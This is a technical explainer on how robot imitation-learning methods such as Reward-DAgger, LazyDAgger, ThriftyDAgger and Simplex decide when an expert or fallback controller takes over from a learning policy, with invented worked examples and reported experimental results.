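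Elapsed time doesn't measure progress in a failed attempt, so the model also learned to choose which of two recordings showed the task done better. Some of these comparisons used expert recordings that the team had partly reversed. The correct progress value decreased over the reversed frames, which taught the model what it looks like when a robot undoes its own work.

#### The two-window rule

Li and colleagues look for sharp drops in the progress score, as when an object slips from the gripper, and for stalls, as when the robot keeps missing a grasp. They measure both with *Spearman's rank correlation*, which compares the order of the scores with their order in time. The correlation is 1 if the score always rises, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if there is no trend.

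The expert takes over if either of these tests is met:

- Over the last 75 steps, the correlation is below −0.9, and the current score is at least 0.05 below the highest score in that window.
- Over the last 225 steps, the correlation is below 0.

At 20 steps per second, the windows last 3.75 and 11.25 seconds. Neither test can trigger a takeover until its window is full.

The table shows two invented runs with the windows shortened to four and eight readings. In one, a cup slips after the fourth reading. In the other, the gripper keeps missing the cup from that point on.

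| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slipping cup, score | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.18 | | | | |
| Correlation, last 4 | | | | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.4 | −1.0 | | | | |
| Missed grasps, score | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Correlation, last 8 | | | | | | | | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

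When the cup slips, the expert takes over at reading 7, when the correlation is −1 and the score has fallen by 0.22. When the gripper keeps missing, the expert takes over only at reading 11, because the long window first has to move past the early progress.

The minimum drop prevents alarms over trivial changes. Scores of 0.400, 0.398, 0.397 and 0.395 also have a correlation of −1, but the fall is only 0.005. The stall test has no minimum change. If a stuck robot's score rises from 0.40 to 0.41 over 11 seconds, the correlation is positive, so the expert would not take over.

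Once the expert takes over, they finish the task, so Reward-DAgger needs no rule for handing control back to the learner. The reward model and the rule for switching to the expert both stay fixed while the learner improves.

### How well the detectors find failures

Li and colleagues compared their rule with five other detectors, two of which come from research on monitoring robots after training.

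*SAFE*'s classifier needs both successful and failed runs. A person has to label each run as a success or a failure, but doesn't have to mark when it went wrong. The version in the comparison, SAFE-LSTM, is a recurrent network, so it carries information from one step to the next. It outputs a failure score at every step.

The other, logpZO, needs only successful runs. Xu and colleagues train a network that gradually transforms observations from these runs until they are distributed like random noise centred on zero. The score for a new observation is its squared distance from zero after the same transformation. In two dimensions, an observation that ends at (0.6, −0.8) scores 1, and one that ends at (3, 4) scores 25. A high score means that the observation is unlike those in successful runs, so logpZO measures novelty. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, it ranked in the top three of nine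 scores in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons. It took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for a method that samples 256 plans at each step.

Scores of this kind can fail on new tasks. In *SAFE*'s simulated tests, a version of logpZO that also used failed runs averaged 71 on tasks it wasn't trained on, compared with 77 for SAFE-LSTM. Random guessing would score 50. With one robot model, OpenVLA, logpZO scored 53 and SAFE-LSTM scored 72. *SAFE* attributes logpZO's weakness to overfitting on the training tasks.

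The remaining detectors were ThriftyDAgger's combination of novelty and risk, Diff-DAgger's denoising loss, and UCF, another uncertainty score for diffusion policies. Li and colleagues call ThriftyDAgger, SAFE-LSTM and logpZO learned detectors because they require training extra models. Diff-DAgger and UCF are post-hoc detectors, which calculate a score from the policy itself.

The test used four tasks from LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks for a robot arm. For each task, the researchers recorded 200 runs of a diffusion policy without help. They used 50 to train SAFE-LSTM and logpZO, and tested all the detectors on the other 150. Reward-DAgger's best balanced accuracy was at least 0.96 on every task, higher than any other detector's. For example, a detector that flags 97% of failures and 5% of successes has a balanced accuracy of 0.96. Reward-DAgger's advantage was largest on two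 of the tasks, and logpZO was competitive at some settings that gave early alarms.

The comparison favours Reward-DAgger in several ways. Its rule needs no training, but the researchers chose its settings for each task from 3,600 combinations, using labelled runs from the same task. They tried only 43 thresholds for each of the other methods. They measured accuracy on runs kept out of the selection, which limits the advantage. SAFE-LSTM had only 50 runs to learn from, and it was designed for large vision-language-action models rather than a small diffusion policy. ThriftyDAgger's risk function came from the end of three rounds of its own training, so it may have estimated the risk for a better learner than the one tested.

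A further test partly addresses the first objection. The researchers chose one setting using four LIBERO tasks and applied it to two others. Balanced accuracy was 1.3 percentage points lower on one and 0.4 higher on the other than with a setting tuned on each new task. Replacing Robometer with another reward model, RynnValue, gave similar results on the two tasks tested.

Robometer's training data included simulated runs from LIBERO, however, so the test is weak evidence of how well it scores unfamiliar tasks. Li and colleagues also used the rule on four real tasks, three of which closely resembled examples in Robometer's training data. On the one that did not, removing a towel and a screwdriver from a basket, the learner's unaided success rate rose over two rounds of training from 75% to 90%, or from 15 to 18 successes in 20 attempts per round.

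### Before harm or only after a mistake

Li and colleagues describe their method as "reactive rather than preemptive". A drop in progress means the robot has already undone some of its work, and a stall means it has already been failing for a while. Both tests also need time to respond. Suppose the score climbs until an object slips, then falls at every step to a new low for the window. With a window of 75 steps, the correlation goes below −0.9 only after 48 falling readings, which take 2.4 seconds, while a cup that falls off a table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds. If the score instead drops at once and then stays level, the correlation never goes below about −0.87, so the expert takes over only when the stall test responds.

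The LIBERO results show the same delay on a larger scale. For a balanced accuracy of at least 0.95, the average alarm came 12 to 18 seconds into a 40-second episode (30% to 45% of the time allowed). Accepting an accuracy of 0.80 brought this forward to between 7 and 9 seconds. These averages count a missed failure as an alarm at 40 seconds. The times are measured from the start of the episode because the researchers did not mark when each failure began, so the delay between a mistake and its alarm is unknown.

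A late alarm can still prevent harm if the mistake is minor. A gripper that misses a block three times has done no damage, and the expert can pick the block up. Progress also sometimes stalls before any damage occurs, as when a robot pushes against a jammed part that has not yet broken. But a progress score provides no warning when a dangerous action looks like success. A car about to hit a pedestrian is still moving along its route, so its score may keep rising until the impact.

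The other detectors do not clearly solve this problem. *SAFE* compares its alarm times with the moments when people judged that a run had failed or needed help, and reports that alarms can come before the failure. But in the runs it illustrates, the alarms come after a missed grasp, a slip or a frozen arm. Xu and colleagues likewise found that logpZO's score jumped at the moment the gripper lost its hold.

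TubeDAgger can act before a collision if the edge of the tube is far enough from the hazard for the expert to steer away. ThriftyDAgger's risk function can also act early in principle, because it learns from how runs end. If runs with a tilted ring tend to fail, the estimated risk should rise while the ring is still above the peg. However, the ThriftyDAgger paper's example of a risky state is a ring that has already jammed, and the paper doesn't measure how early the alarms come. Li and colleagues suggest adding a world model to predict the results of the learner's next actions, so that the expert could take over before the robot carried them out.

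## Setting the thresholds for takeover and hand-back

These danger signals are numbers, so the designer has to choose the value at which the expert takes over. A lower threshold catches more dangerous states but interrupts the learner more often when nothing is wrong. Most methods also need a rule for giving control back, and a poor rule can do as much damage as a poor takeover threshold.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

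Suppose a robot takes 10,000 steps, of which 100 are dangerous, and its safety policy gives each step a danger score. The table uses invented numbers to show what three thresholds might do with the same scores.

| Threshold | Dangerous steps flagged | Dangerous steps missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2 | 1,980 | 5% |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
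| High | 60 | 40 | 99 | 38% |

The medium threshold flags 90% of the dangerous steps and only 5% of the safe ones, for a balanced accuracy of 92.5%. About 85% of its alarms are still false, because there are 99 safe steps for every dangerous one. If 2,000 of the 10,000 steps were dangerous, the same threshold would flag 1,800 of them and raise 400 false alarms, so 82% of its alarms would be real. A detector that does well on an even mix of successes and failures may therefore annoy the person who has to respond to its alarms. The problem gets worse as the learner improves, because dangerous states become rarer.

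The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Moving from the medium threshold to the low one prevents eight misses and adds 1,485 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss does more harm than about 186 false alarms. Moving from high to medium prevents 30 misses and adds 396 false alarms, or about 13 for each miss prevented. The low threshold might suit a car driving among pedestrians, and the high one might suit a gripper that can try again.

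If the safety policy outputs an accurate probability of danger, the designer can calculate the cut-off. When a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the expert should take over once the probability exceeds 1/(k + 1). For k = 9, the cut-off is 10%. SafeDAgger's cut-off of one half corresponds to k = 1, where both errors are equally bad, and its probability is that of a large discrepancy rather than of danger.

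Counting errors step by step overstates both false alarms and missed dangers. Alarms tend to occur on consecutive steps, so 495 false alarms might amount to only 50 interruptions. The safety policy may also detect a danger one step after missing it.

### Flagging a chosen share of states

Zhang and Cho set τ, the limit on discrepancy, so that about 20% of the first training examples counted as unsafe. This is easy to do with stored data, but the 20% isn't based on how many states are dangerous. If 1% of states are dangerous, a rule that flags 20% of them will have a false alarm rate of at least 95% among its alarms. The 20% also doesn't determine how often the reference policy drives. On the test tracks, the reference policy drove between 7% and 11% of the time with the first learner, because the classifier applies its own cut-off and the tracks were new.

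Hoque and colleagues start with the same 20% rule for LazyDAgger, then raise the takeover threshold by trial and error. They point out that each new value requires another full experiment, which adds to the supervisor's work. Kelly and colleagues instead set their threshold from the moments when human drivers took over, but this requires someone to watch the car.

In ThriftyDAgger, the supervisor instead sets a budget, the share of time steps at which the robot should request help. The algorithm then sets each takeover threshold at a *quantile*, the value that a chosen share of the scores exceed. With a budget of 1% and 5,000 states visited by the learner, the novelty threshold is the value that only the 50 most novel states exceed. The algorithm calculates the risk threshold the same way from the risk scores, and it recalculates both thresholds after every episode.

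For the ring task, *ThriftyDAgger* reports that novelty triggered a switch at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, against a target of 1%. Because either signal can trigger a switch, the combined rate can exceed the target even when each signal's rate is close to it. The paper's totals are 84 takeovers in 5,847 robot-controlled steps, or about 1.4%.

The budget also limits how often takeovers begin, but not how long they last. The ring training ran for 10,000 steps, and the human controlled the robot for 4,153 of them, which is the paper's total of human actions minus the initial demonstrations. A supervisor who agreed to a 1% budget would have operated the robot about 42% of the time.

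### Conformal calibration

*Conformal calibration* is a way of choosing a quantile so that it comes with a statistical guarantee. To limit false alarms on successful runs, a designer could proceed as follows:

1. Record n successful runs and note the highest danger score in each.
2. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate α.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and use number m as the threshold, where m = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

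With 99 runs and α = 0.05, m is 95. If the next successful run comes from the same process, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the calibration scores, so the chance that it exceeds the 95th smallest calibration score is at most 5%. This holds for any distribution of scores.

The guarantee requires the calibration runs and the new run to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. In practice, the robot must meet the same mix of conditions in use as it did during calibration. A new camera, an unfamiliar object or a different learner can break this assumption. The guarantee also does not limit missed alarms. A score made of random numbers would satisfy it but catch only about 5% of failures.

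Small samples make the threshold erratic. With 20 runs and α = 0.05, m is 20, so the threshold is the highest score recorded, and one odd run can move it a long way. With fewer than 19 runs, the formula gives no threshold at all. Li and colleagues left three detectors, UCF, SAFE-LSTM and logpZO, out of their real-robot tests because those methods needed fresh runs after each update, and calibration on 20 runs was "highly unstable". In the task of putting a marker into a cup, the first learner succeeded 20% of the time, so 20 runs would have produced only about four successes.

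*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) presents CRSAIL, which scores a state's novelty by its distance to the fifth-nearest state in the expert's data. Before interactive training begins, CRSAIL runs the first learner without the expert and sets the threshold so that a share α of the visited states score above it. During training, the learner acts alone for whole episodes, and the expert afterwards labels the states above the threshold. CRSAIL therefore selects which states the expert labels but doesn't protect the robot.

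In principle, α is the share of states that the expert will label. Firouzkouhi and colleagues set it to 0.93 on two simulated tasks, but the expert labelled only about 28% as many states as under DAgger in a task where an arm pushed an object, and about 3% as many in one where a cart balanced a double pendulum. The shares fell because each new label brings more of the learner's states close enough to labelled ones. The researchers acknowledge that the formal guarantee is only "an idealized reference", since the learner keeps changing and successive states in a run depend on each other.

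The exact value of α mattered fairly little between 0.91 and 0.99, at least on the pushing task. Every run reached the expert's level at all the values tested in that range, compared with 60% to 80% of runs at α = 0.5. ThriftyDAgger's budget was less reliable in the same experiments. With targets of 10%, 25% and 40% on three tasks, it used 9.8%, 27.6% and 64.5% as many labels, respectively, as DAgger, which labels every step.

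Another approach updates the calibration online, as labels arrive. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends this approach to cases where the expert provides labels only occasionally. Its purpose, however, is to detect changes in the *expert's* behaviour and request more feedback when they occur.

### Why retraining makes a threshold stale

When the learner changes, its danger scores can change too. Suppose an ensemble's variance is 0.004 on ordinary bends and 0.020 at unfamiliar junctions, and the designer sets the takeover threshold at 0.010. After another round of training, the networks agree more closely everywhere, and the figures fall to 0.001 and 0.008. The learner may still fail at the junctions, where the variance is now eight times that on the bends, but the expert never takes over.

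A fixed threshold can be too lenient for a novice learner and too strict for an improved one. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* shows both errors in a driving simulator. Under EnsembleDAgger's fixed threshold, a novice learner got no help when the car ahead turned suddenly, while a proficient one triggered a request for help on a curve it could handle.

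A quantile threshold that is recalculated after each round flags the same share of states however good the learner is. Firouzkouhi and colleagues found that periodic recalibration kept the query rate roughly constant when it should have been falling, so they calibrate once and keep the threshold. This suits a score based on distance, since a given distance from the expert's data means the same thing whichever learner is in control. It would not solve the ensemble's problem, because the scale of the ensemble's score changes.

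#### The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism

The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), published in 2025, retrains the danger score alongside the learner and recalculates the threshold as it goes.

1. For the first two runs, the expert watches and intervenes whenever necessary.
2. The algorithm trains a function Q(s, a), which scores how likely the expert would be to intervene if the learner took action a in state s. The target is −1 for the expert's own action. For the learner's action, it is +1 if that action differs from the expert's by more than a limit ε.
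3. The learner then drives, and the expert takes over when Q exceeds a threshold β. The algorithm sets β so that 5% of the states stored from the learner's own driving score above it.
4. The expert hands back control when the actual discrepancy is at most ε, which is the average discrepancy on the expert's data.

The loss for step 2 is

L = E[(Q(s, a′) + 1)²] + E[f × (Q(s, a) − 1)²]

Here a′ is the expert's action, a is the learner's, and f is 1 if they differ by more than ε and 0 otherwise. When the learner starts to agree with the expert in some state, f becomes 0 there and no longer pushes the score towards +1. A second loss pulls the score for each step towards the discounted highest score available in the next state, so that a state leading to trouble gets a high score before the trouble starts.

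Requests can become rarer only if the states the learner now meets score lower than many of the stored states, which include difficult ones from its earlier driving. The paper's explanation, that scores fall as the learner improves, is incomplete. If every score fell by the same amount, β would fall with them, and 5% of the stored states would still lie above it.

On a simple test road, AIM requested help less often as training went on. After 2,000 training steps, it requested help only near some traffic cones and a roadblock. After 4,000 steps, it requested none, while ThriftyDAgger still requested help at both places.

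The main experiments used MetaDrive, a driving simulator with traffic and obstacles, and MiniGrid, in which an agent finds its way through a series of rooms. Each method could use up to 2,000 steps of the expert's time. For HG-DAgger, that included steps when the expert was only watching.

| Method | MetaDrive, success alone | MetaDrive, expert's share of training steps | MiniGrid, success alone | MiniGrid, expert's share of training steps |
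|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 82% | 24% | 63% | 9% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 21% | 42% | 27% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 60% | 55% | 38% | 36% |
| HG-DAgger | 61% | 45% | 20% | 12% |
| The expert itself | 84% | – | 78% | – |

In MetaDrive, AIM produced a better learner than ThriftyDAgger did with about the same amount of expert driving, although AIM used the expert for a slightly larger share of steps. In MiniGrid, AIM also reduced the expert's work, using about 400 expert actions compared with 2,000 for ThriftyDAgger.

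These results support AIM's score more than adjusting the threshold. ThriftyDAgger also recalculated its quantiles throughout training, so EnsembleDAgger was the only one of the two robot-gated rivals with a fixed takeover threshold. Without the second loss, AIM's success rate in MetaDrive dropped from 82% to 57%, about the same as ThriftyDAgger's. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from anticipating trouble.

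All the experts were neural networks. Even in the first two runs, the simulated expert followed a fixed rule and intervened whenever its action differed enough from the learner's. The paper's stated aim is for AIM to learn when a person would intervene, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

People may also find a changing rule harder to follow. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, a 2026 study of robots exploring with a human supervisor, a learned request policy beat fixed thresholds in simulation, but users in the study with people trusted the threshold alerts slightly more. The paper suggests that this was because those alerts follow obvious signs of failure, such as the robot stopping.

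#### Keeping the signal independent of the learner

Reward-DAgger and TubeDAgger avoid stale scores by using signals that do not depend on the learner's network, but their designers still have to choose thresholds. Li and colleagues tuned Reward-DAgger's settings on one simulated task and tested them on three others. Balanced accuracy fell by an average of 1.6 to 7.7 percentage points, depending on how much accuracy the tuning could give up for earlier alarms. In the worst case, alarms came 53% later than with settings tuned on the new task at the same accuracy.

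They suspect that the settings, chosen from thousands of combinations, overfit to chance features of one task's runs. Tuning on three tasks worked much better. With a tolerance of two percentage points, average accuracy on the remaining task did not fall, and alarms came about 7% later. Settings tuned on only one task will probably do worse on others.

### How much the choice matters

*TubeDAgger* includes the widest comparison of thresholds, with several settings each for LazyDAgger and TubeDAgger. The table gives the learner's reward after training. LazyDAgger's thresholds are distances between actions, and TubeDAgger's are fractions of the tube's radius.

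| Method | Hand back below | Take over above | Ant | HalfCheetah | Double pendulum | Single pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LazyDAgger | 0.1 | 0.5 | 7,963 | 9,561 | 8,953 | 1,000 |
| LazyDAgger | 0.1 | 1 | 8,018 | 9,676 | 8,863 | 1,000 |
| LazyDAgger | 0.5 | 1 | 5,885 | 8,645 | 2,692 | 1,000 |
| LazyDAgger | 1 | 3 | 5,473 | 7,975 | 1,928 | 710 |
| LazyDAgger | 2 | 5 | 5,241 | 5,536 | 268 | 24 |
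| TubeDAgger | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7,763 | 7,338 | 9,082 | 1,000 |
| TubeDAgger | 0.7 | 0.9 | 7,897 | 5,192 | 9,083 | 1,000 |
| TubeDAgger | 0.8 | 1 | 7,754 | 4,365 | 9,084 | 1,000 |
| TubeDAgger | 0.9 | 1 | 4,320 | −340 | 5,577 | 511 |

LazyDAgger's learner balanced the single pendulum perfectly at the three strictest settings, but at the loosest it dropped the pendulum almost immediately and got a reward of 24. The expert presumably took over so rarely that the learner got few corrections. Firouzkouhi and colleagues left LazyDAgger out of their comparison because, in their pilot tests, it often failed to query the expert at all and stopped improving.

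*TubeDAgger* states that its rule needs no tuning for each task, provided the tube is reasonably tight. The results in the last row contradict this. On the single pendulum, the reward of 511 has a standard deviation of 516, which suggests that some runs succeeded fully and others failed outright. In a second version, where the tube covered the expert's actions as well as the states, the same setting scored 22. Across the other settings, the reward on HalfCheetah still ranged from 4,365 to 7,338.

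The paper also describes TubeDAgger as more robust than LazyDAgger, but LazyDAgger's test was more severe, because its hand-back threshold was varied by a factor of 20 and TubeDAgger's by less than two.

The table also shows the effect of each threshold separately. TubeDAgger's last two settings differ only in when the expert hands back control, yet the reward drops on every task between them. When LazyDAgger's hand-back threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and its takeover threshold stays at 1, the reward drops on every task except the single pendulum, and on the double pendulum it falls from 8,863 to 2,692. Raising the takeover threshold from 0.5 to 1, with hand-back at 0.1, changes very little.

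### Handing control back

SafeDAgger uses one threshold for both takeover and hand-back. If the danger signal hovers near it, control switches between the learned policy and the expert every few steps. An expert who has control for a thirtieth of a second can't correct anything, and a human wouldn't have time to react.

LazyDAgger addresses this with *hysteresis*, using different thresholds for switching on and off. A thermostat works this way when it starts the heating at 18 degrees and stops it at 21. In the invented run below, L is the learner and E is the expert. For simplicity, the discrepancies are the same whoever is in control, and the classifier predicts them correctly.

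| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| One threshold at 0.50 | L | E | L | E | L | E | L | L | L |
| Take over at 0.50, hand back below 0.25 | L | E | E | E | E | E | E | E | L |

Using two thresholds instead of one reduces the number of switches from six to two but raises the number of expert actions from three to seven. The expert still acts at step 8 because LazyDAgger makes the comparison after the expert has chosen an action, so the learner resumes on the next step. Hysteresis therefore reduces interruptions but requires more expert driving, which is worthwhile when each change of control takes a person much longer than a single action.

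#### What LazyDAgger changes

LazyDAgger takes over on a classifier's prediction, like SafeDAgger, but makes three changes once the expert is in control:

- It decides when to hand back by comparing the learner's proposed action with the expert's actual one, so an error in the classifier can't end the takeover.
- It requires this discrepancy to fall below a stricter threshold. In simulation, Hoque and colleagues set it at a tenth of the takeover threshold on two tasks and at half on the third.
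- It adds random noise to the expert's actions before the robot carries them out, while storing the original action as the label.

The noise pushes the robot into a wider range of states around the place where the learner needed help. If the expert steers at 0.10, for example, the car might steer at 0.25, and the expert's next label shows how to correct the drift. Without noise, the expert might always return along the same narrow path. On a real vehicle, the designer would have to keep the noise small enough for the expert to recover from it.

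In the simulated running and walking tasks, LazyDAgger switched 79% less often than SafeDAgger on HalfCheetah, 56% less on Walker2D and 46% less on Ant. Its learner matched or beat those of the other methods. Hoque and colleagues then removed two of the changes, one at a time. Using the classifier's prediction to decide when to return control made the learner worse on two tasks and about the same on Walker2D. Removing the noise made it worse on all three.

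Both reduced versions also requested fewer expert actions, so some of the full method's advantage may come from having more data rather than better data. The paper has no version that differs only in using equal thresholds, but it does vary the hand-back threshold, and reward and workload are not very sensitive to it. The sweeps in *TubeDAgger* show much larger effects, possibly because they cover a different range. Hoque and colleagues' usual takeover threshold on the ant task works out at about 0.16, while *TubeDAgger* tested values from 0.5 to 5.

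#### Adding a test of risk

ThriftyDAgger hands back control only when both the discrepancy and the estimated risk are low. The risk limit is the median estimated risk of the states the learner has visited, so half of those states fail the test. This lengthens takeovers, as the totals for the ring task's 10,000 training steps show.

| Method | Takeovers | Steps under human control | Average length in steps |
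|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 5 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 12 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 87 | 936 | 11 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 60 | 2,555 | 43 |
| ThriftyDAgger, full | 84 | 4,153 | 49 |

The full method and the novelty-only version began almost the same number of takeovers, but the full method's takeovers lasted more than four times as long. A designer who wants shorter takeovers can use a quantile above the median. Reward-DAgger and Diff-DAgger never hand back control within an episode.

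#### The fabric trial

Hoque and colleagues compared the switching rules in cloth-folding trials on a physical robot. They trained one policy on 20 demonstrations and ran it ten times alone, ten times with SafeDAgger's rule and ten times with LazyDAgger's. A person supplied the corrections by clicking and dragging on an image of the cloth. Each trial allowed at most 15 actions.

| Rule | Successes | Context switches | Human actions | Robot actions |
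|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 of 10 | – | – | 119 |
| SafeDAgger | 2 of 10 | 53 | 34 | 108 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 of 10 | 21 | 43 | 47 |

LazyDAgger got the cloth to the folding stage in all ten trials. Under SafeDAgger, the robot used up its 15 actions in five trials while still making slow progress. If the two switching rules were equally good, a gap this large would appear only about 2% of the time. SafeDAgger's takeovers were short and often ended before the cloth was past the difficult stage. The person made between one and two corrections per takeover on average, compared with about four under LazyDAgger.

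The trial did not test hysteresis, however. The paper's appendix shows that the takeover and hand-back thresholds were equal and that no noise was added. The only difference between the rules was that LazyDAgger compared the learner's and expert's actual actions before handing back. This comparison requires no extra work when the expert is already in control, and it seems to have been enough to prevent the premature returns.

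It could not help when the classifier failed to request a takeover, which caused both of LazyDAgger's failures and three of SafeDAgger's eight.

Results on the ring task suggest that missed requests can outweigh the benefit of longer takeovers. With a human available after training, LazyDAgger succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts and SafeDAgger in 17, even though LazyDAgger's learner succeeded twice as often as SafeDAgger's when working alone. A possible reason, given in *ThriftyDAgger*'s appendix, is that the researchers set LazyDAgger's takeover threshold at 0.015 and SafeDAgger's at 0.008, so LazyDAgger's classifier was trained to allow nearly twice the discrepancy before requesting help.

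## Whether the fallback can still recover

Even a correct alarm doesn't help if the fallback policy cannot recover from the state in which it takes over. For example, no driver can stop a car that is ten metres from a wall and moving at 50 miles an hour. The learner has to give up control while the fallback can still recover, so the right time to switch depends on what the fallback can do as well as on the learner's mistakes.

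### The recoverable set

The *recoverable set* contains the states from which the fallback, acting alone from then on, keeps the system safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the largest set R that contains no unsafe state and that the system never leaves while the fallback is in control. That is, if a state s is in R, so is f(s, β(s)), the state that follows when the fallback takes its action β(s).

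Suppose a car is heading for a wall and the fallback simply brakes as hard as it can. From speed v, with deceleration a, it stops within

v² / (2a)

With a = 8 metres per second squared, the braking distance is 31 metres at 50 mph and 8 metres at 25 mph. A car 20 metres from the wall can therefore stop in time at 25 mph but not at 50. SafeDAgger's safety policy receives one camera frame at a time, which shows roughly how far away the wall is but not how fast the car is approaching it.

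A different fallback would have a different recoverable set. For example, a driver who can steer might avoid the wall from 20 metres. But some states lie outside the recoverable set of every possible fallback. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) includes a simulated test with a car that can steer but not brake. The car moves at 1 metre per second and turns at up to 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest circle has a radius of 0.8 metres. If it heads straight for the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres, it will crash unless it starts turning at least 0.52 metres before the edge.

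Some fallbacks are weak because the system cannot undo its own actions. Phan and colleagues simulate an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a diabetic patient but cannot counteract too large a dose. The most it can do is switch off the pump. The patient is recoverable only if blood glucose would then stay above the danger level, which may stop being true long before the glucose reading looks dangerous.

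SafeDAgger's training target records only whether two steering angles are close, and TubeDAgger's tube shows only where the expert goes. Neither shows whether the fallback could recover. A designer with a simulator can label recoverability directly by running the fallback. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, do this for a ball that rolls through a maze, using braking as the fallback. They label a logged action as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or a block during that action or the ten braking actions that follow. A classifier trained on these labels predicts whether the fallback would still succeed after the learner's next action.

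### How early the alarm has to come

In SafeDAgger's extra run, the safety policy predicted the learner's deviation one second (30 frames) ahead. A car travels about 22 metres in that time at 50 mph, the top speed for which Zhang and Cho considered their control rate sufficient. They concluded that SafeDAgger was realistic to deploy because the results were similar to those of the main experiment. But their fallback was a program that took over instantly, so the run did not test whether one second is enough for a person to take over.

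The second is measured back from the moment when the two policies would disagree, not from the crash. Suppose the expert would start braking 40 metres from the wall and the learner would not. Suppose also that the discrepancy includes braking, unlike SafeDAgger's. The table shows what happens at 50 mph with the brakes described above.

| Alarm | Distance from wall | Program takes over at once | Person needs 1 second | Person needs 2 seconds |
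|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the policies disagree | 40 m | Stops | Hits the wall at 33 mph | Hits the wall at 50 mph |
| One second earlier | 62 m | Stops | Stops | Hits the wall at 33 mph |

A longer forecast gives a person more time but is harder to get right, because other drivers may do something unexpected in the meantime. Training on recordings of the reference policy's driving can also make the forecast wrong, because the frame one second later shows where the reference policy took the car, and the learner might have taken it somewhere else.

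Hoque and colleagues explain that people take time to help a robot because they have to interrupt their own work, get hold of the controls and understand the situation. LazyDAgger treats this delay as a burden on the supervisor rather than a danger, because it assumes that the robot can pause the task until the person is ready. This assumption is reasonable for folding cloth, which stays in place between actions. A simulated runner can also be paused in mid-stride, but a car on a motorway keeps moving while the person gets ready to take over.

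Pausing a moving vehicle requires its own fallback, such as a program that brakes a car or keeps a drone hovering. The person can then take as long as they need to take over from a stable state. The alarm has to come early enough for the program to stabilize the vehicle, but the person's reaction time no longer affects whether the vehicle crashes.

### How missed alarms add up

A small error rate at each step can become a large one over a drive. If a safety policy has a 0.1% chance of missing a needed takeover at each step, and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 300 steps is

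1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

At 30 steps per second, that is a 26% chance in ten seconds of driving. Over a minute, it rises to 83%.

Successive frames look almost the same, so a classifier that misses a danger in one frame will probably miss it in the next. If the same misses came in runs of 30 frames, a ten-second drive would have only about a 1% chance of containing a run, but each run would last one second, during which the car would travel 22 metres.

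A missed alarm does harm only if the miss lasts until the fallback can no longer recover. In the wall example, the alarm is due 40 metres from the wall and the car needs 31 metres to stop. The car travels 75 centimetres per frame, so the program has about 12 frames to spare. If it misses the alarm in one frame, it can still trigger the takeover in the next.

Correlation between the classifier's misses matters most when there is little time to recover. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of dangerous frames, and the fallback can succeed only if an alarm comes within three frames. If the misses are independent, the classifier misses all three frames one time in a thousand. If whatever causes a miss in one frame also causes misses in the other two, it misses all three one time in ten.

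Mootz and colleagues found errors of this second kind. They set their filter's threshold to accept about 2% of hazardous actions. A filter that used the features of the robot's planner met this target overall but accepted 15% of the hazardous actions involving a movable block. The block was visible in the camera images, but the planner's features omitted it. They then built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, and it accepted the hazardous action in 116 pairs. Checking more frames would not have helped, because the features omitted the block in all of them.

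The 2% bound, like GoTube's bound for a single time step, covers one action and not a whole episode, which can last 60 actions in the maze. The researchers also calibrated the threshold on random actions, while a planner or a learner chooses its actions and may encounter a different mix of hazards.

### A fallback that does the task or one that only stays safe

Zhang and Cho's rule-based driver can both avoid a crash and finish the lap, but only because it reads the simulator's true state. On a real road, a designer would usually have to choose between a person, who knows how to drive but reacts slowly, and a simple program that reacts immediately but can only stop or stabilise the vehicle.

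The simple program is also easier to verify, and *Simplex*, an established architecture for safe control, relies on this. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safe controller in Simplex does not have to be as capable as the advanced one. But what counts as safe depends on the setting. Stopping suits a slow rover among fixed obstacles but is dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway, and an aeroplane in flight can't stop at all.

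### Simplex and its neural version

A Simplex system has an advanced controller that performs well but may be unsafe, a baseline controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. The decision module switches to the baseline controller if the advanced controller's next action would take the system out of the baseline controller's recoverable set within one time step. In the original design, the baseline controller then stays in control until someone switches the advanced controller back on.

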